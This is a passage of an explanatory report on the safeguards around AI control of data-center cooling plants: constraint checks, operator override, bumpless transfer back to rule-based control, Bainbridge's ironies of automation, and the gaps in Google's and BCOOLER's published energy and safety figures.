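next reading = ½ × current reading + stored effect

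next stored effect = current action

The reading has to stay at or below 1. It starts at 0.5 with no stored effect, and the controller takes an action of size 1:

| Step | Reading | Stored effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.5 | 0 |
| One step later | 0.25 | 1 |
| Two steps later | 1.125 | Depends on the next action |

Warm water may have left the cooling tower but not yet reached the sensor. A check that looks only one step ahead would approve an action because the reading falls at first, but after that no action can prevent the constraint violation. BCOOLER's predictions covered 15 minutes in three five-minute steps, so they could catch a delay this short but not one of an hour.

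The 2017 paper, by researchers at Google, proposes a way to find actions that stay safe over a whole series of steps. It starts from one action that is known to be safe, such as running the fans and the water flow very high, which is expensive but keeps the air cold. The method then works like this:

1. Fit a simple linear model of the plant to the data so far, and calculate a bound ε on how wrong the model is likely to be.
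2. Take all the settings within a distance δ of the safe action.
3. Search for the worst case, meaning any model within ε and any series of settings within δ that would break a limit over the next 20 steps.
4. If the search finds no violation, double δ and search again. If it finds one, narrow down the largest δ that still passes.
5. Try random settings inside this region, use the results to improve the model, and repeat.

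As the model improves, ε shrinks and the region grows. In a simulation based on one fan coil (a fan and a water coil that cool server-room air), a model error of more than about 2 percent reduced the region to only the original safe action. After 20,000 readings, about a week's worth from one fan coil, growing up to 14 regions at once gave an error bound about a quarter smaller than growing one.

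The guarantee is limited because the search for the worst case is approximate and might miss a violation. The experiments tested only whether the average reading would stay within its limit. The method also assumes that the plant behaves linearly, and the simulation had only one safety limit.

When Google tested a controller on a real server floor, the safeguards were simpler. Lazic and colleagues kept each fan and valve within a fixed range, based on historical data, and limited how far it could move every 30 seconds. While the controller was exploring, it chose each new setting like this:

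next setting = max(lowest, min(highest, current setting + random step))

The random step was never larger than a fixed size, because big jumps can wear out the equipment. In a made-up example, a fan with a range of 30 to 80 percent and a maximum step of 2 points would need at least 25 steps, or 12.5 minutes, to go from one end to the other. The limit gives people and other safeguards some time to react to a mistake, but it also slows the controller down when the room suddenly needs more air.

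These constraints all applied to the controller's actions. For temperature and air pressure, its calculation included target values and a penalty for missing them, but no hard limits. In about a day of testing after three hours of exploration, both were very close to their targets in about 86 percent of the data, and the researchers estimated that the method could cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9 percent. They don't report how often any limit was exceeded. Where no historical data exist, they suggest starting with a cautious range and expanding it gradually, much as Google planned to do with its cooling plants.

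A recent hotel system takes the same approach. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) limit their software to moving a chilled-water valve by 10 percentage points every five minutes, so opening it fully takes at least 50 minutes. The software measures each change from the last command the valve carried out, whoever issued it, so the valve doesn't jump when control changes hands. Nothing in this layer is learned, so training can't loosen it. The controller has run only in "shadow" mode, in which the system records its choices without carrying them out.

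### Correcting an action or simulating it first

The methods described so far rule actions out. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) instead describes a method that makes the smallest change to an unsafe action that is predicted to make it safe. Data-center cooling was one of the paper's motivating examples, and its co-author Cosmin Paduraru later became one of the two lead authors of the 2022 paper.

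Their method uses a neural network to estimate *g*, which describes how much each setting affects the reading that has a limit. If *c* is the current reading, *C* is the limit and *a* is the proposed action, the correction is:

λ = max(0, (*c* + *g*·*a* − *C*) / (*g*·*g*))

corrected action = *a* − λ*g*

In an invented example, the room is at 79°F with a limit of 80°F. Making the chilled water 1°F warmer raises the room temperature by 0.6°F, and speeding up the pumps by one notch lowers it by 0.8°F, so *g* is (0.6, −0.8). The controller proposes making the water 2°F warmer and slowing the pumps by one notch. The predicted room temperature is 79 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 81°F, 1°F over the limit. Since *g*·*g* is 1, λ is also 1. The corrected action is to make the water 1.4°F warmer and slow the pumps by 0.2 of a notch, which brings the prediction to exactly 80°F.

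The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. Suppose the water pressure is also too high, and the pumps have to slow by at least half a notch to bring it down. The original proposal did that, but the corrected one doesn't, so fixing the temperature breaks the pressure limit. Making the water 1°F warmer and slowing the pumps by half a notch would satisfy both, but finding that combination takes a more complicated calculation. With 24 observation constraints, BCOOLER's team would have run into this problem often. They chose to search through a list of candidate actions partly because it is hard to build a network whose output satisfies so many limits.

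Dalal and colleagues report no violations while their controller was learning, but they tested it in simulated physics tasks in which an object had to stay away from boundaries. They also trained *g* beforehand on 1,000 runs of random actions per task, ending each run if it broke a limit. Nobody would take random actions in a working cooling plant, so *g* would have to be trained on existing records.

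A detailed simulation of the plant can test actions without that risk. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "digital twin", a simulated copy of a data center that is continually adjusted to match sensor readings. Several controllers propose actions, and the twin simulates each one. The software replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one and picks the best. An expert can review the choice before it reaches the plant.

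The published results come from controlling the twin, not the real data center. The best controller used 4.09 percent less energy than a conventional program and kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C throughout. The twin's error in predicting the cooling plant's power was 1.86 percent, nearly half as large as the saving.

The researchers also trained the controllers in the same twin that later tested them. If the twin overestimates how much cooling one pump provides, the controllers will learn to rely on one pump and still pass the test. A twin would be a more independent check on a controller like Google's, which learned from the plant's records. Its simulated physics could show that one pump moves less water than two, even if the plant had never run on one. Engineers would still have to calibrate the twin with the plant's sensors, so a thermometer that reads 2°F too low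 could make the twin inaccurate too.

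## Operator override and automatic return to rule-based control

The uncertainty filter and the constraint checks will let some bad actions through, so a plant also needs ways to end AI control. It can end for three kinds of reason:

| | A person steps in | The plant breaks a limit | The software can't act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it? | An operator objects to what the plant is doing | A sensor reading goes past a safety limit | The link to the cloud fails, or no permitted action is left |
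| Who or what notices? | The operator | Monitoring software | Software at the site, or the AI system itself |
| What takes over at Google? | Rule-based control | A "neutral state" | Google hasn't said |
| What took over in BCOOLER's trials? | Rule-based control | Rule-based control | Rule-based control, if no action was left |

Gamble and Gao write that operators can leave AI control at any time, that their decision takes priority over any AI action, and that the plant then returns to its on-site rules. They don't describe the mechanism, but BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, provides one way to do it. BACnet gives each setting 16 priority levels, with level 1 the highest, and the equipment follows the command with the highest priority. If the rules always write their setpoint at level 16, the AI writes at level 10 and operators write at level 8, an operator's command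 overrides the other two. If the AI's command disappears and there is no operator command, the rules' setpoint takes effect at once because the rules never stopped writing it.

### Monitoring and the neutral state

Continuous monitoring compares the plant's actual readings with its limits. It needs some tolerance, because a controller that settles close to a limit will sometimes drift over it. BCOOLER was removed from control only when it broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. If the limit were 45°F and the tolerance 1°F, for example, BCOOLER would keep control with water at 45.6°F but lose it at 46.2°F. A smaller tolerance protects the building better but ends AI control more often over brief, small violations. Luo and colleagues don't give the tolerances they used, and Gamble and Gao don't mention any.

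A broken link to the cloud disables the AI, and also the monitoring unless that runs in the local control system. Google hasn't said where its monitoring runs.

Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state either. They list it separately from the rules that serve as a backup, so it may be a temporary condition before the rules take over. It could be any of these:

- **The last settings.** Holding them avoids any jolt and works well for a short break in communication. After a violation, though, the last settings are probably the ones that caused it.
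- **Fixed safe settings**, such as extra pumps and cold water. These protect the servers in most weather but waste energy, and the change could be large.
- **Rule-based control.** It responds to current conditions, but only if the sensors and the local control system are working.

Amazon's data centers use fixed settings for a similar purpose. Their cooling is supposed to go to maximum if the control system stops working, according to The Stack (2026).

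The cloud can't warn a site that the link between them has failed, so the site usually has a watchdog timer that ends AI control if, for example, two scheduled messages in a row don't arrive. Google's "constant communication" safeguard may work this way. BCOOLER could fill small gaps in a sensor's data with an earlier reading, but Luo and colleagues don't describe what happened if the whole link failed. When BCOOLER had no action to send, because of a software bug or the conflicting constraints described earlier, rule-based control resumed.

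### Why the switch has to be gradual

The AI's setpoints can be far from those the rules would choose. Suppose the AI has been holding the pressure in the chilled-water pipes at 14 psi, and the rules take over and raise it to 20 psi. If the building's valves don't have time to react, the flow rises with the square root of the pressure, so it jumps by about 20 percent and the pumps need about 70 percent more power.

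Chillers handle a sudden setpoint change even less well. Suppose the AI has been running one chiller with its water at 47°F, and the rules set it to 42°F. One chiller can't cool the water that far quickly, so the rules start a second. Together they cool it below 42°F, the rules stop one, and the water starts to warm again. If a chiller can start only once every two hours, as at one of BCOOLER's sites, the plant may then have only one chiller running when it needs two.

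Control engineers call the solution "bumpless transfer". The main technique is to have the idle controller keep track of the settings in use, so that it starts from them when it takes over. This matters most for rules that include feedback, which often calculate a setpoint like this:

setpoint = *K* × error + *I*

Here the error is how far a reading is from its target, *K* is a constant, and *I* is a running total that grows as long as the error lasts. Suppose the rules raise the pipe pressure whenever the most open valve in the building is more than 90 percent open. The AI is holding 14 psi and that valve is 94 percent open, so the error is 4 percentage points. The idle rules can't change the pressure, so the error remains and *I* climbs until the rules' setpoint reaches its maximum of 20 psi. When the rules take over, the setpoint jumps from 14 to 20 psi.

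To prevent this, engineers reset the total at the moment of transfer:

*I* = current setpoint − *K* × error

If *K* is 0.25, *I* becomes 14 − 1 = 13. The first output from the rules is then 13 + 1 = 14 psi, the pressure the plant is already running at. After that, the pressure rises slowly if the valve stays too far open.

Engineers can also limit how fast a setpoint moves. With a limit of 1°F every five minutes, going from 47 to 42°F takes 25 minutes. They can give the new controller the equipment's recent history, such as when each chiller last started, so that it doesn't restart a machine too soon.

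A slow transfer is a drawback if the plant is already too warm. One compromise is to add cooling quickly and remove it slowly. Gamble and Gao promise both automatic failover and smooth transfer but don't say how they balanced the two. Luo and colleagues say only that the building management system had been modified to switch safely between its own rules and an outside controller. They discarded two hours of data after each switch, which gives an idea of how long a plant can take to settle.

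A transfer can also fail. In August 2019, a conventional cooling-control system at an Amazon data center in Tokyo was switching from one of its computers to another, which had to collect the latest plant data from the equipment. A bug caused far too many messages to be sent during this exchange, and the control system stopped responding (Computer Business Review, 2019). In part of the data center, the cooling shut down instead of going to maximum. Operators tried a "purge" mode meant to blow out the hot air, but that also failed.

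Staff then had to check and reset the equipment by hand, with what Amazon called "minimum visibility" into its condition. According to Amazon's timeline, reproduced in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1* (2019), servers began shutting down at 8:36 p.m. and the chillers came back at 11:21 p.m. No AI was involved, but a smooth transfer from AI to rule-based control would depend on the same kind of exchange.

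### Rules for removing and readmitting the AI

In BCOOLER's trials, the building ran on rule-based control by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Either the developers or Trane could turn BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After that, only Trane could turn it back on, again by hand.

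Much less is known about Google's own system:

| | BCOOLER's trials | Google's data centers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which controller is the default? | Rule-based control | Not stated |
| Who lets the AI in? | The operator of the building management system, with a switch | Not stated |
| Who can end AI control? | The developers or Trane | Data-center operators |
| What ends it automatically? | Too large a violation, or no action to send | A violation of the safety limits |
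| Who can bring the AI back? | Trane, after a manual removal | Not stated |

The trials made AI control easier to stop than to start. Its switch was on the building's side, so a fault in the cloud software couldn't turn the AI back on.

Luo and colleagues mention the manual restart only for cases in which a person had removed BCOOLER. If BCOOLER could return by itself after a violation, it might break the same limit and lose control repeatedly all night, with the chillers starting and stopping each time. A manual restart prevents that and makes someone look into the cause. The team discovered some faulty data only when they noticed that BCOOLER had lost control. However, with a manual restart the plant may stay on rule-based control until somebody is free to investigate. If BCOOLER lost control because of an empty action set, which could clear up within minutes, an automatic return after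 a short waiting period would be reasonable.

### How long an operator has

Gamble and Gao write that Google's operators are "always in control". This is true in the sense that operators may end AI control at any time. This override protects the servers only if an operator sees the problem, judges it correctly and acts before the room gets too hot.

A data center can overheat within minutes if cooling stops completely. In February 2008, all seven chillers at Hosting365, an Irish hosting company, shut down at once. The temperature rose by about 2°C a minute, parts of the room passed 40°C within 15 minutes, and servers began to shut down, according to Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* (2008). At that rate, a room at Google's usual 27°C would reach 40°C in six and a half minutes.

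Some rooms would have less time than that. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* reports a study by Kishor Khankari in which cabinets using 2.5 kW lasted 3 minutes 15 seconds with supply air at 65°F, but only 1 minute 15 seconds at 75°F. Warmer air saves energy but leaves less time to respond in an emergency. Cabinets using 1.5 kW lasted well over five minutes.

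Racks now use far more power. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical rack averaged about 11 kW across the data centers surveyed, and 24 percent of operators had some racks of 30 kW or more. If the time shrank in proportion to the power, an 11 kW cabinet with 65°F air would last about 44 seconds. This estimate is crude because it ignores the heat absorbed by the extra metal in bigger servers and by the cold water in the pipes.

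Power cuts are a common cause of cooling loss. The servers keep running on batteries and producing heat, while the cooling usually stops. Full cooling typically takes two to three minutes to return, according to a study described in Mission Critical and commissioned by Active Power, which sells backup equipment. Upsite cites a Dell paper in which putting the fans on batteries as well extended the safe time in a dense room from ten seconds to five minutes.

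These figures are for a total loss of cooling. A bad AI setting would usually leave most of the cooling running, and the room would warm more slowly:

warming rate ≈ rate with no cooling × (1 − share of heat still removed)

With the Hosting365 rate of 2°C a minute and a room that starts at 27°C:

| Share of heat still removed | Warming rate | Time to reach 40°C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2°C a minute | 6.5 minutes |
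| 50% | 1°C a minute | 13 minutes |
| 80% | 0.4°C a minute | About 33 minutes |
| 90% | 0.2°C a minute | 65 minutes |

An operator could realistically correct a moderately bad setting in time, but if the cooling stopped, only an automatic response would be fast enough. Google presumably designed automatic failover partly for this reason.

Staff sometimes can't reach the equipment. In June 2021, a control system failure disabled several air handlers at an Amazon data center in Frankfurt, the IT site Petri reported. The fire-suppression system then went off and removed oxygen from the air, so staff couldn't enter the room for about an hour, according to the trade publication DCD. An override that works from a control room avoids this problem unless the control system itself has failed.

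### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a person may be a poor backup for an automatic system even when there is time to act. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Those parts are watching the system and taking over when it fails.

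Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice if the alarms stop working.

Taking over is hard because the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A data-center operator has less time than that when the room is warming at 2°C a minute.

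Operators' skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions. Someone out of practice may make it swing back and forth around the target, and then can't tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. This loss of skill matters more because a takeover usually means that something is already wrong. Better automation requires fewer takeovers and so gives operators less practice, which is why Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training.

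Her point about judgment applies especially well to Google's system. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, people can't check those decisions one by one. They can only decide whether the results seem acceptable. Google's operators had seen counterintuitive settings turn out to be right when they tried the 2016 recommendations and again during the 2018 tornado watch. Ending AI control at every surprise would lose much of the energy saving, but operators who had learned to accept surprises might also accept a faulty setting.

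Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a chiller is slowly clogging, the AI might make up for it with colder tower water. The supply water would stay within its limit, so monitoring would not detect the fault. If an operator then ended AI control on a hot day for an unrelated reason, the rules would return the tower water to 70°F and the clogged chiller couldn't keep up. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also watch for unusual changes in a plant's readings, and wrote that they "should fail obviously".

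Clearer explanations might help operators judge the AI's choices. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) used a simulation of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling to train language models to imitate cooling controllers and explain each action in plain words. They also turned the controllers into decision trees that engineers can read. The trees seem more useful for safety, because a language model's explanation may sound right without matching the calculation that produced the action.

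### Whether the fallback is ready

Much of Bainbridge's argument is about manual control, which an override at Google doesn't require. The override switches the plant to a tested automatic program that runs the same way even after a year of disuse. The operator only has to decide when to switch. A needless switch loses some energy savings for a few hours, so operators can switch when in doubt.

This reply works well for BCOOLER's trials. Engineers had tuned Trane's program beforehand, so it was in good condition, and the two controllers alternated daily, so it was never out of use for long. The results for one site run from July 19 to November 1, 2021, with a pause in August.

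Automatic return to rule-based control is a less convincing safeguard for a plant that the AI has run continuously for years. The rules stay the same while heat exchangers clog, sensors drift and new servers give off more heat, and engineers who no longer see the rules running have little reason to retune them. A rarely used transfer can also contain an undiscovered bug, as Amazon learned in Tokyo. Amazon responded by disabling the type of failover that had triggered the bug and training its local staff to deal with a repeat. If the rules fail too, staff have to run the plant by hand, and Bainbridge's argument applies in full.

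The best solution is probably to switch to rule-based control on a schedule. Doing this one day a month would give up about 3 percent of the savings, but it would test the switch, show whether the rules still work and give operators some practice. Bainbridge suggested something similar: a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible.

Google hasn't said whether it switches plants back to rule-based control to compare the rules with the AI. Its 2018 results don't suggest that it does, because they compare the AI with the plants' performance before AI control began, which doesn't require running the rules again.

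Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls the loss of skills an often-overlooked risk of AI tools. More than half of the operators in the institute's 2026 survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates, so many data centers may be short of the people Bainbridge thought they would need.

### How far operators trust AI with the settings

The same survey asks operators which decisions they would allow an AI system to make, assuming it had been adequately trained on past data. Donnellan and colleagues give the results for two years:

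| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Changing equipment configurations | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed uses | 6% | 9% |

The 31 percent figure is closest to Google's system because the report describes this use as setting parameters, such as cooling setpoints, within predefined ranges. Google's software also switched some equipment on and off, which a cautious respondent might have counted as a configuration change.

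The fall from 35 to 31 percent could be chance. With about 600 respondents each year, it is only about one and a half standard errors, even if the respondents were a random sample. The broader trend is clearer, since APMdigest reported in 2024 that trust in AI for running data centers had fallen three years in a row. Jacquie Davis, an Uptime Institute analyst, told Dubie, writing for Network World, that the latest drop suggests many operators are still far from ready to give AI much control.

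The survey didn't specify the type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers reflect reports about consumer chatbots. A chatbot's mistakes aren't good evidence about a controller that chooses a water temperature from a permitted range. Unlike most of the people surveyed, Google's operators had worked with the AI's recommendations for up to two years and had asked for something that needed less effort.

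Even so, 37 percent of data-center vendors already offered AI features in a separate survey, Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), and cooling optimization was one of the two most common uses. Another 38 percent had no plans to offer any, citing low customer demand as one of their main reasons.

Donnellan and colleagues say that the few organizations with experience of specialized AI tend to keep their results private to protect a competitive advantage, and that the resulting lack of public case studies is slowing adoption.

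## What the public record shows about performance

The 2018 announcement has a graph of the system's energy savings but no figures on its safety. Savings and safety need to be judged separately, because a plant can save a lot of electricity while running its servers too warm, or stay within every limit and save nothing.

### The 2018 energy graph

The graph by Gamble and Gao runs from September 2017 to July 2018 and plots the improvement in kW/ton over the plants' performance before AI control. The improvement was 12 percent when autonomous control launched and about 30 percent nine months later. These are Google's own figures, and the post doesn't include the data behind them.

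The line is labeled "trailing twelve-month AI performance". A twelve-month average suits a cooling plant because it covers every season, so one cold January can't make the plant look more efficient than it is. But at launch the software had not yet controlled the plant for twelve months, so the early averages either included months before autonomous control or covered only the time since launch.

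This matters for what the rise means. Here are two invented histories:

| Months since launch | Steady system: saving that month | Improving system: saving that month | Average on the graph, in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 36% | 24% | 18% |
| 6 | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 9 | 36% | 48% | 30% |

In the steady case, the average always covers twelve months. The saving was 12 percent in each month before launch, perhaps because operators were following some of the software's recommendations, and has been 36 percent in every month since. The average climbs 2 points a month only because a new month at 36 percent replaces an old one at 12 percent. In the improving case, the average covers only the time since launch, and the saving itself grows by 4 points a month.

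Gamble and Gao present the graph as evidence that such systems get better with more data. The steady system in the table has an identical graph, although it learned nothing after launch. The improving system ends up saving 48 percent, more than even the 2016 headline figure, so the averaging probably explains at least part of the rise.

Both hypothetical systems were saving more than 30 percent by the end, so their averages would have kept rising. Google's later post with results for 2019 still reported a saving of around 30 percent. The real savings may have leveled off, newer sites may have lowered the average, or Google may have reused the old number.

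The baseline is also uncertain, because a plant can become more efficient just by carrying more load. Suppose a plant's pumps and controls always draw 100 kW, and each ton of cooling takes another 0.4 kW. At 500 tons, the plant uses 0.6 kW/ton. If Google adds servers and the load grows to 1,000 tons, it uses 0.5 kW/ton, which is 17 percent less, with no change in how the plant is run. Gamble and Gao don't describe a correction for load or weather. Google may have made one, but readers can't tell how much of the 30 percent came from the AI.

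### Eighty million training examples

The graph's other line shows the number of "training examples" rising from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao don't define the term. It can't mean one example per five-minute snapshot, because one plant would take about 760 years to produce 80 million snapshots.

The graph shows an increase of about 68 million snapshots in ten months, more than the whole company could have produced. Google owned 15 data centers around that time. If each had one plant and recorded it every five minutes, they would have added about 1.3 million.

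The software may have recorded data from the plants much more often than it controlled them. Recording three plants every second would add about 79 million examples in ten months, which is in the right range. Google may also have counted each machine separately, or counted each reading once for every network trained on it.

Under any of these explanations, the number is a poor measure of how much the networks had learned. Two readings taken a second apart are almost identical, so a network learns hardly more from 300 of them than from one. The variety of weather, loads and settings in the data matters much more, but the graph doesn't show it.

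The line is also nearly straight, at about 7 million new examples a month. At that rate, the 12 million examples at launch would have taken less than two months to collect, so it seems that either the count leaves out most of the plants' older records or Google recorded data less often in the past. The steady rate also suggests that the number of plants supplying data stayed about the same during those months.

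### The missing safety figures

Gamble and Gao write that the system is "operating safely and dependably", and they give no numbers to support this. Someone on the team may have mentioned a figure in a talk or interview, but these would be the most useful ones to have:

| Figure missing from the 2018 post | What it would help to show |
| --- | --- |
| Share of actions that the uncertainty filter removed | Whether the filter did much, or blocked nearly everything |
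| Violations of safety limits, with their size and length | How often a bad action got past the checks |
| Automatic failovers | How often the plant needed its backup, and whether the switch was smooth |
| Operator overrides, with the reasons | How often people disagreed with the software |
| Near misses | Which problems almost became violations |
| Results with one safeguard switched off | Whether that safeguard added anything to the others |

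Override counts would be hard to interpret without the hours of operation, since ten overrides in a week at one plant would be much more alarming than ten in a year across fifteen plants.

Some counts would also be hard to interpret alone. A plant with no overrides may have an excellent controller or operators who have stopped paying attention. Comparing overrides with violations would help, because rising violations with no overrides would show that the supervision wasn't working.

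Switching off the uncertainty filter in a working data center would be reckless, but Google could use its logs to estimate how much the filter adds. Each time the filter removes an action, the software could record whether the constraint checks would have removed it anyway. If they nearly always would have, the filter adds little. The logs can't show what a removed action would have done to the plant, so this method would measure how much the safeguards overlap, not how many accidents the filter prevents.

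### The 2022 trials

The closest measured evidence comes from two live trials of BCOOLER, which Luo and colleagues ran for about three months each. One was at a university, where a chiller plant cooled several buildings, and the other was at a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

BCOOLER and Trane's program ran the plant on alternating days. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on any given weekday every other week, so both got a fair mix of weekdays and weekends. They also ran in similar weather.

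Daily turns don't remove every difference, so the team sorted the hours into groups by outdoor temperature and cooling load. They compared the two controllers only within a group, then averaged the differences, counting each group in proportion to the time spent in it. In this invented example, the plant has three groups:

| Conditions | Hours | Conventional program | BCOOLER | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
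| Cool, low load | 300 | 200 kW | 160 kW | 20% |
| Mild, medium load | 500 | 400 kW | 360 kW | 10% |
| Hot, high load | 200 | 700 kW | 679 kW | 3% |

The average saving, weighted by hours, is 11.6 percent, but total energy use falls by only 9 percent because the plant uses most of its energy in the conditions where BCOOLER saves less. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts. If they averaged percentages, their results somewhat overstate the energy saved, because the real BCOOLER also did best in cool weather and at low loads.

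"Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning" reports savings of about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other, without a margin of error. These figures account for the extra energy BCOOLER used while exploring. Trane's program was already well tuned, so the team expects that BCOOLER would save more at an average plant.

The savings at one site grew during the trial, much as they did on Google's graph. Luo and colleagues are more cautious than Google about the reason. They suggest that BCOOLER may have learned from more data, that the team fixed software faults, or that fall weather gave it more room to save energy, but they couldn't separate the three effects.

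To assess safety, the BCOOLER paper compares how often each controller kept within each observation constraint, and reports the results for one of the two sites. BCOOLER satisfied the constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the conventional program. This is weaker than the introduction's claim that the system saves energy "while satisfying system constraints".

An average rate also doesn't show how serious the violations were. Over three months of alternating days, BCOOLER would have been in control for about 1,080 hours at each site. A 1 percent violation rate could mean breaking a limit by a tenth of a degree for about 14 minutes each day it ran, or breaking one for 11 hours in a row on the hottest weekend.

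Automatic failover further complicates the comparison. The conventional program took over after a large violation, so the published rate describes BCOOLER together with its backup. Without the backup, BCOOLER might have broken the limits more often or for longer. Luo and colleagues don't report how many times the conventional program took over.

### From two buildings to Google's data centers

The trials are good evidence that an algorithm similar to Google's can run real chillers for weeks, save energy and respect the limits about as well as a well-tuned program. Using them to estimate performance in Google's data centers is much harder.

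BCOOLER's 9 to 13 percent energy savings don't contradict Google's 30 percent, because they use very different baselines. For example, if tuning the old rules saved 10 percent and AI saved 12 percent compared with the tuned rules, the combined savings compared with the plant's past would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.88, or about 21 percent. Google's engineers were also modifying the controls to prepare for AI, and its comparison with the past would include any improvement from those changes.

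Other differences could raise or lower the savings. Google had more data, and its steadier cooling load probably made predictions easier. But its plants were already efficient, and it had restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings. BCOOLER saved least when the load was high, probably because there is little to decide when machines run near full capacity. A data center's load is always large, although one with plenty of spare chillers and towers may rarely run them near capacity.

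The safety results are even harder to transfer to Google's data centers. Google's software had fewer constraints because it didn't decide how many chillers to run, and a steady load should make sudden violations rarer. But the consequences can be more serious in a data center, because servers that lose their cooling can overheat in minutes, while a shopping center that gets a degree too warm has uncomfortable customers.

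The alternating days also made the trials less demanding, because BCOOLER never had to run a plant for longer than about a day before the conventional program took over. A problem that takes a week to build up would have had little chance to appear. The developers were watching closely too. A controller that has run a data center for years, with operators who are used to it, faces different risks.

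### Google's reports on cooling outages

Google publishes reports when a data-center failure interrupts its cloud services. These reports may include information about the AI controller, since a serious cooling failure might lead to one.

The best-known case is the failure in London on July 19, 2022, when the city reached 39°C. The company's report, Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), gives this timeline, converted here to London time:

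- **2:33 p.m.** Google's engineers receive an alert about two cooling systems at one data center.
- **3:02 p.m.** Engineers start working on the problem.
- **4:06 p.m.** Google shuts down 42 percent of its preemptible virtual machines in the region, which customers rent on the understanding that Google can stop them at short notice. This reduces the heat.
- **6:05 p.m.** Engineers decide to power down the data center to prevent damage.
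- **10:13 p.m.** The cooling works again.

Google blamed extraordinary heat and the simultaneous failure of multiple redundant cooling systems. The summary, root cause and list of remedies in its report don't mention an AI controller. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* pointed out that they also don't explain why the cooling systems failed.

This omission doesn't show whether the controller was involved. Google has never listed the sites that use it, so the London plant may have been running on conventional rules. If the AI was in control, it might have left too little cooling in reserve, or it might have given the engineers more time. It might also have made no difference, because any controller would have been running all the available cooling on a record hot day.

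Google Cloud (2026) reports that in July 2026 a 3-millisecond voltage dip knocked a chiller controller offline at a third-party data center in the Netherlands. The controller did not send the water pumps a restart command, so the chillers shut down. Construction work had taken the redundant cooling out of service. Two hours later, the room had reached 44°C.

Google's engineers received the alert about rising room temperatures 80 minutes after the pumps stopped, although some of the equipment had raised alarms sooner. Staff restored the cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual, and it had recovered fully after 4 hours and 41 minutes. Google promised earlier warnings for cooling problems. Nothing in the account points to an AI controller, and the plant belonged to another company, so Google's software seems unlikely to have been running it.

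In October 2026, a London data center lost power, not cooling, but the cause is relevant to two-layer verification. Staff had disconnected one utility feed for repairs, and the other had a cable fault. Google Cloud (2026) found that the two controllers for the backup generators ran identical logic and read the same sensors. The sensors detected voltage on the disconnected feed, so both controllers treated the site as powered and neither started the generators.

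A redundant controller did not help, and when staff tried to transfer the load remotely, a safety interlock blocked them because of the same misleading reading. They began switching to a standby supply by another route, but the batteries ran out before they finished.

Google was evidently willing to describe a faulty controller in detail in 2026. The 2022 report has no such detail about the cooling failure, so its failure to mention AI is weaker evidence that AI was not involved than the same omission would be in the newer reports. Outage reports also omit nearly all the safety figures listed as missing in the table, because a plant can exceed a temperature limit, switch to its rule-based controls and recover without any customer noticing.

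### What other teams disclose

The most useful published results from a working data center are in a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues for a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. The team came from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the company Global Data Solutions.

Unlike Google in 2018, they give both the running time (2,000 hours) and the number of violations (none). This makes it possible to work out how much the clean record proves. If violations happen at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

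*e*^(−*rT*)

If violations occur at an average rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours falls to 5 percent when *rT* is about 3. So 2,000 hours without a violation gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/2,000 per hour, or about 13 a year. That limit is reassuring for small violations, which a plant can tolerate now and then, but it is a weak guarantee against one that would shut down the servers.

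More operating hours would allow a much tighter estimate. If Google ran ten plants for five years without a serious violation, the same calculation would put the upper limit on the rate at about one serious violation per plant every 17 years. Google may have such a record, and if it published it, outsiders would learn more from it than from any description of the safeguards.

How much these savings reduce a site's total electricity use also depends on cooling's share of that total. Cooling uses 30 to 40 percent of a typical data center's electricity, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. At such a site, the 14 to 21 percent cut in cooling energy that Zhan and colleagues report would reduce total electricity use by about 4 to 8 percent. The earlier estimate for a Google site put cooling at only about 4 percent of the total, so a 30 percent cut there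 would save a little over 1 percent.

Google's other controller, for the server floor, has a more detailed published test than the cooling-plant system. Lu and colleagues compared about a day of their controller with a week of the old one. Their controller was cheaper to run overall, but cost about 12 percent more when the server load was low and the water arriving from the plant was cool. Google's 2018 post about the cooling plants doesn't break down the savings by operating conditions, so readers can't see where the AI did badly.

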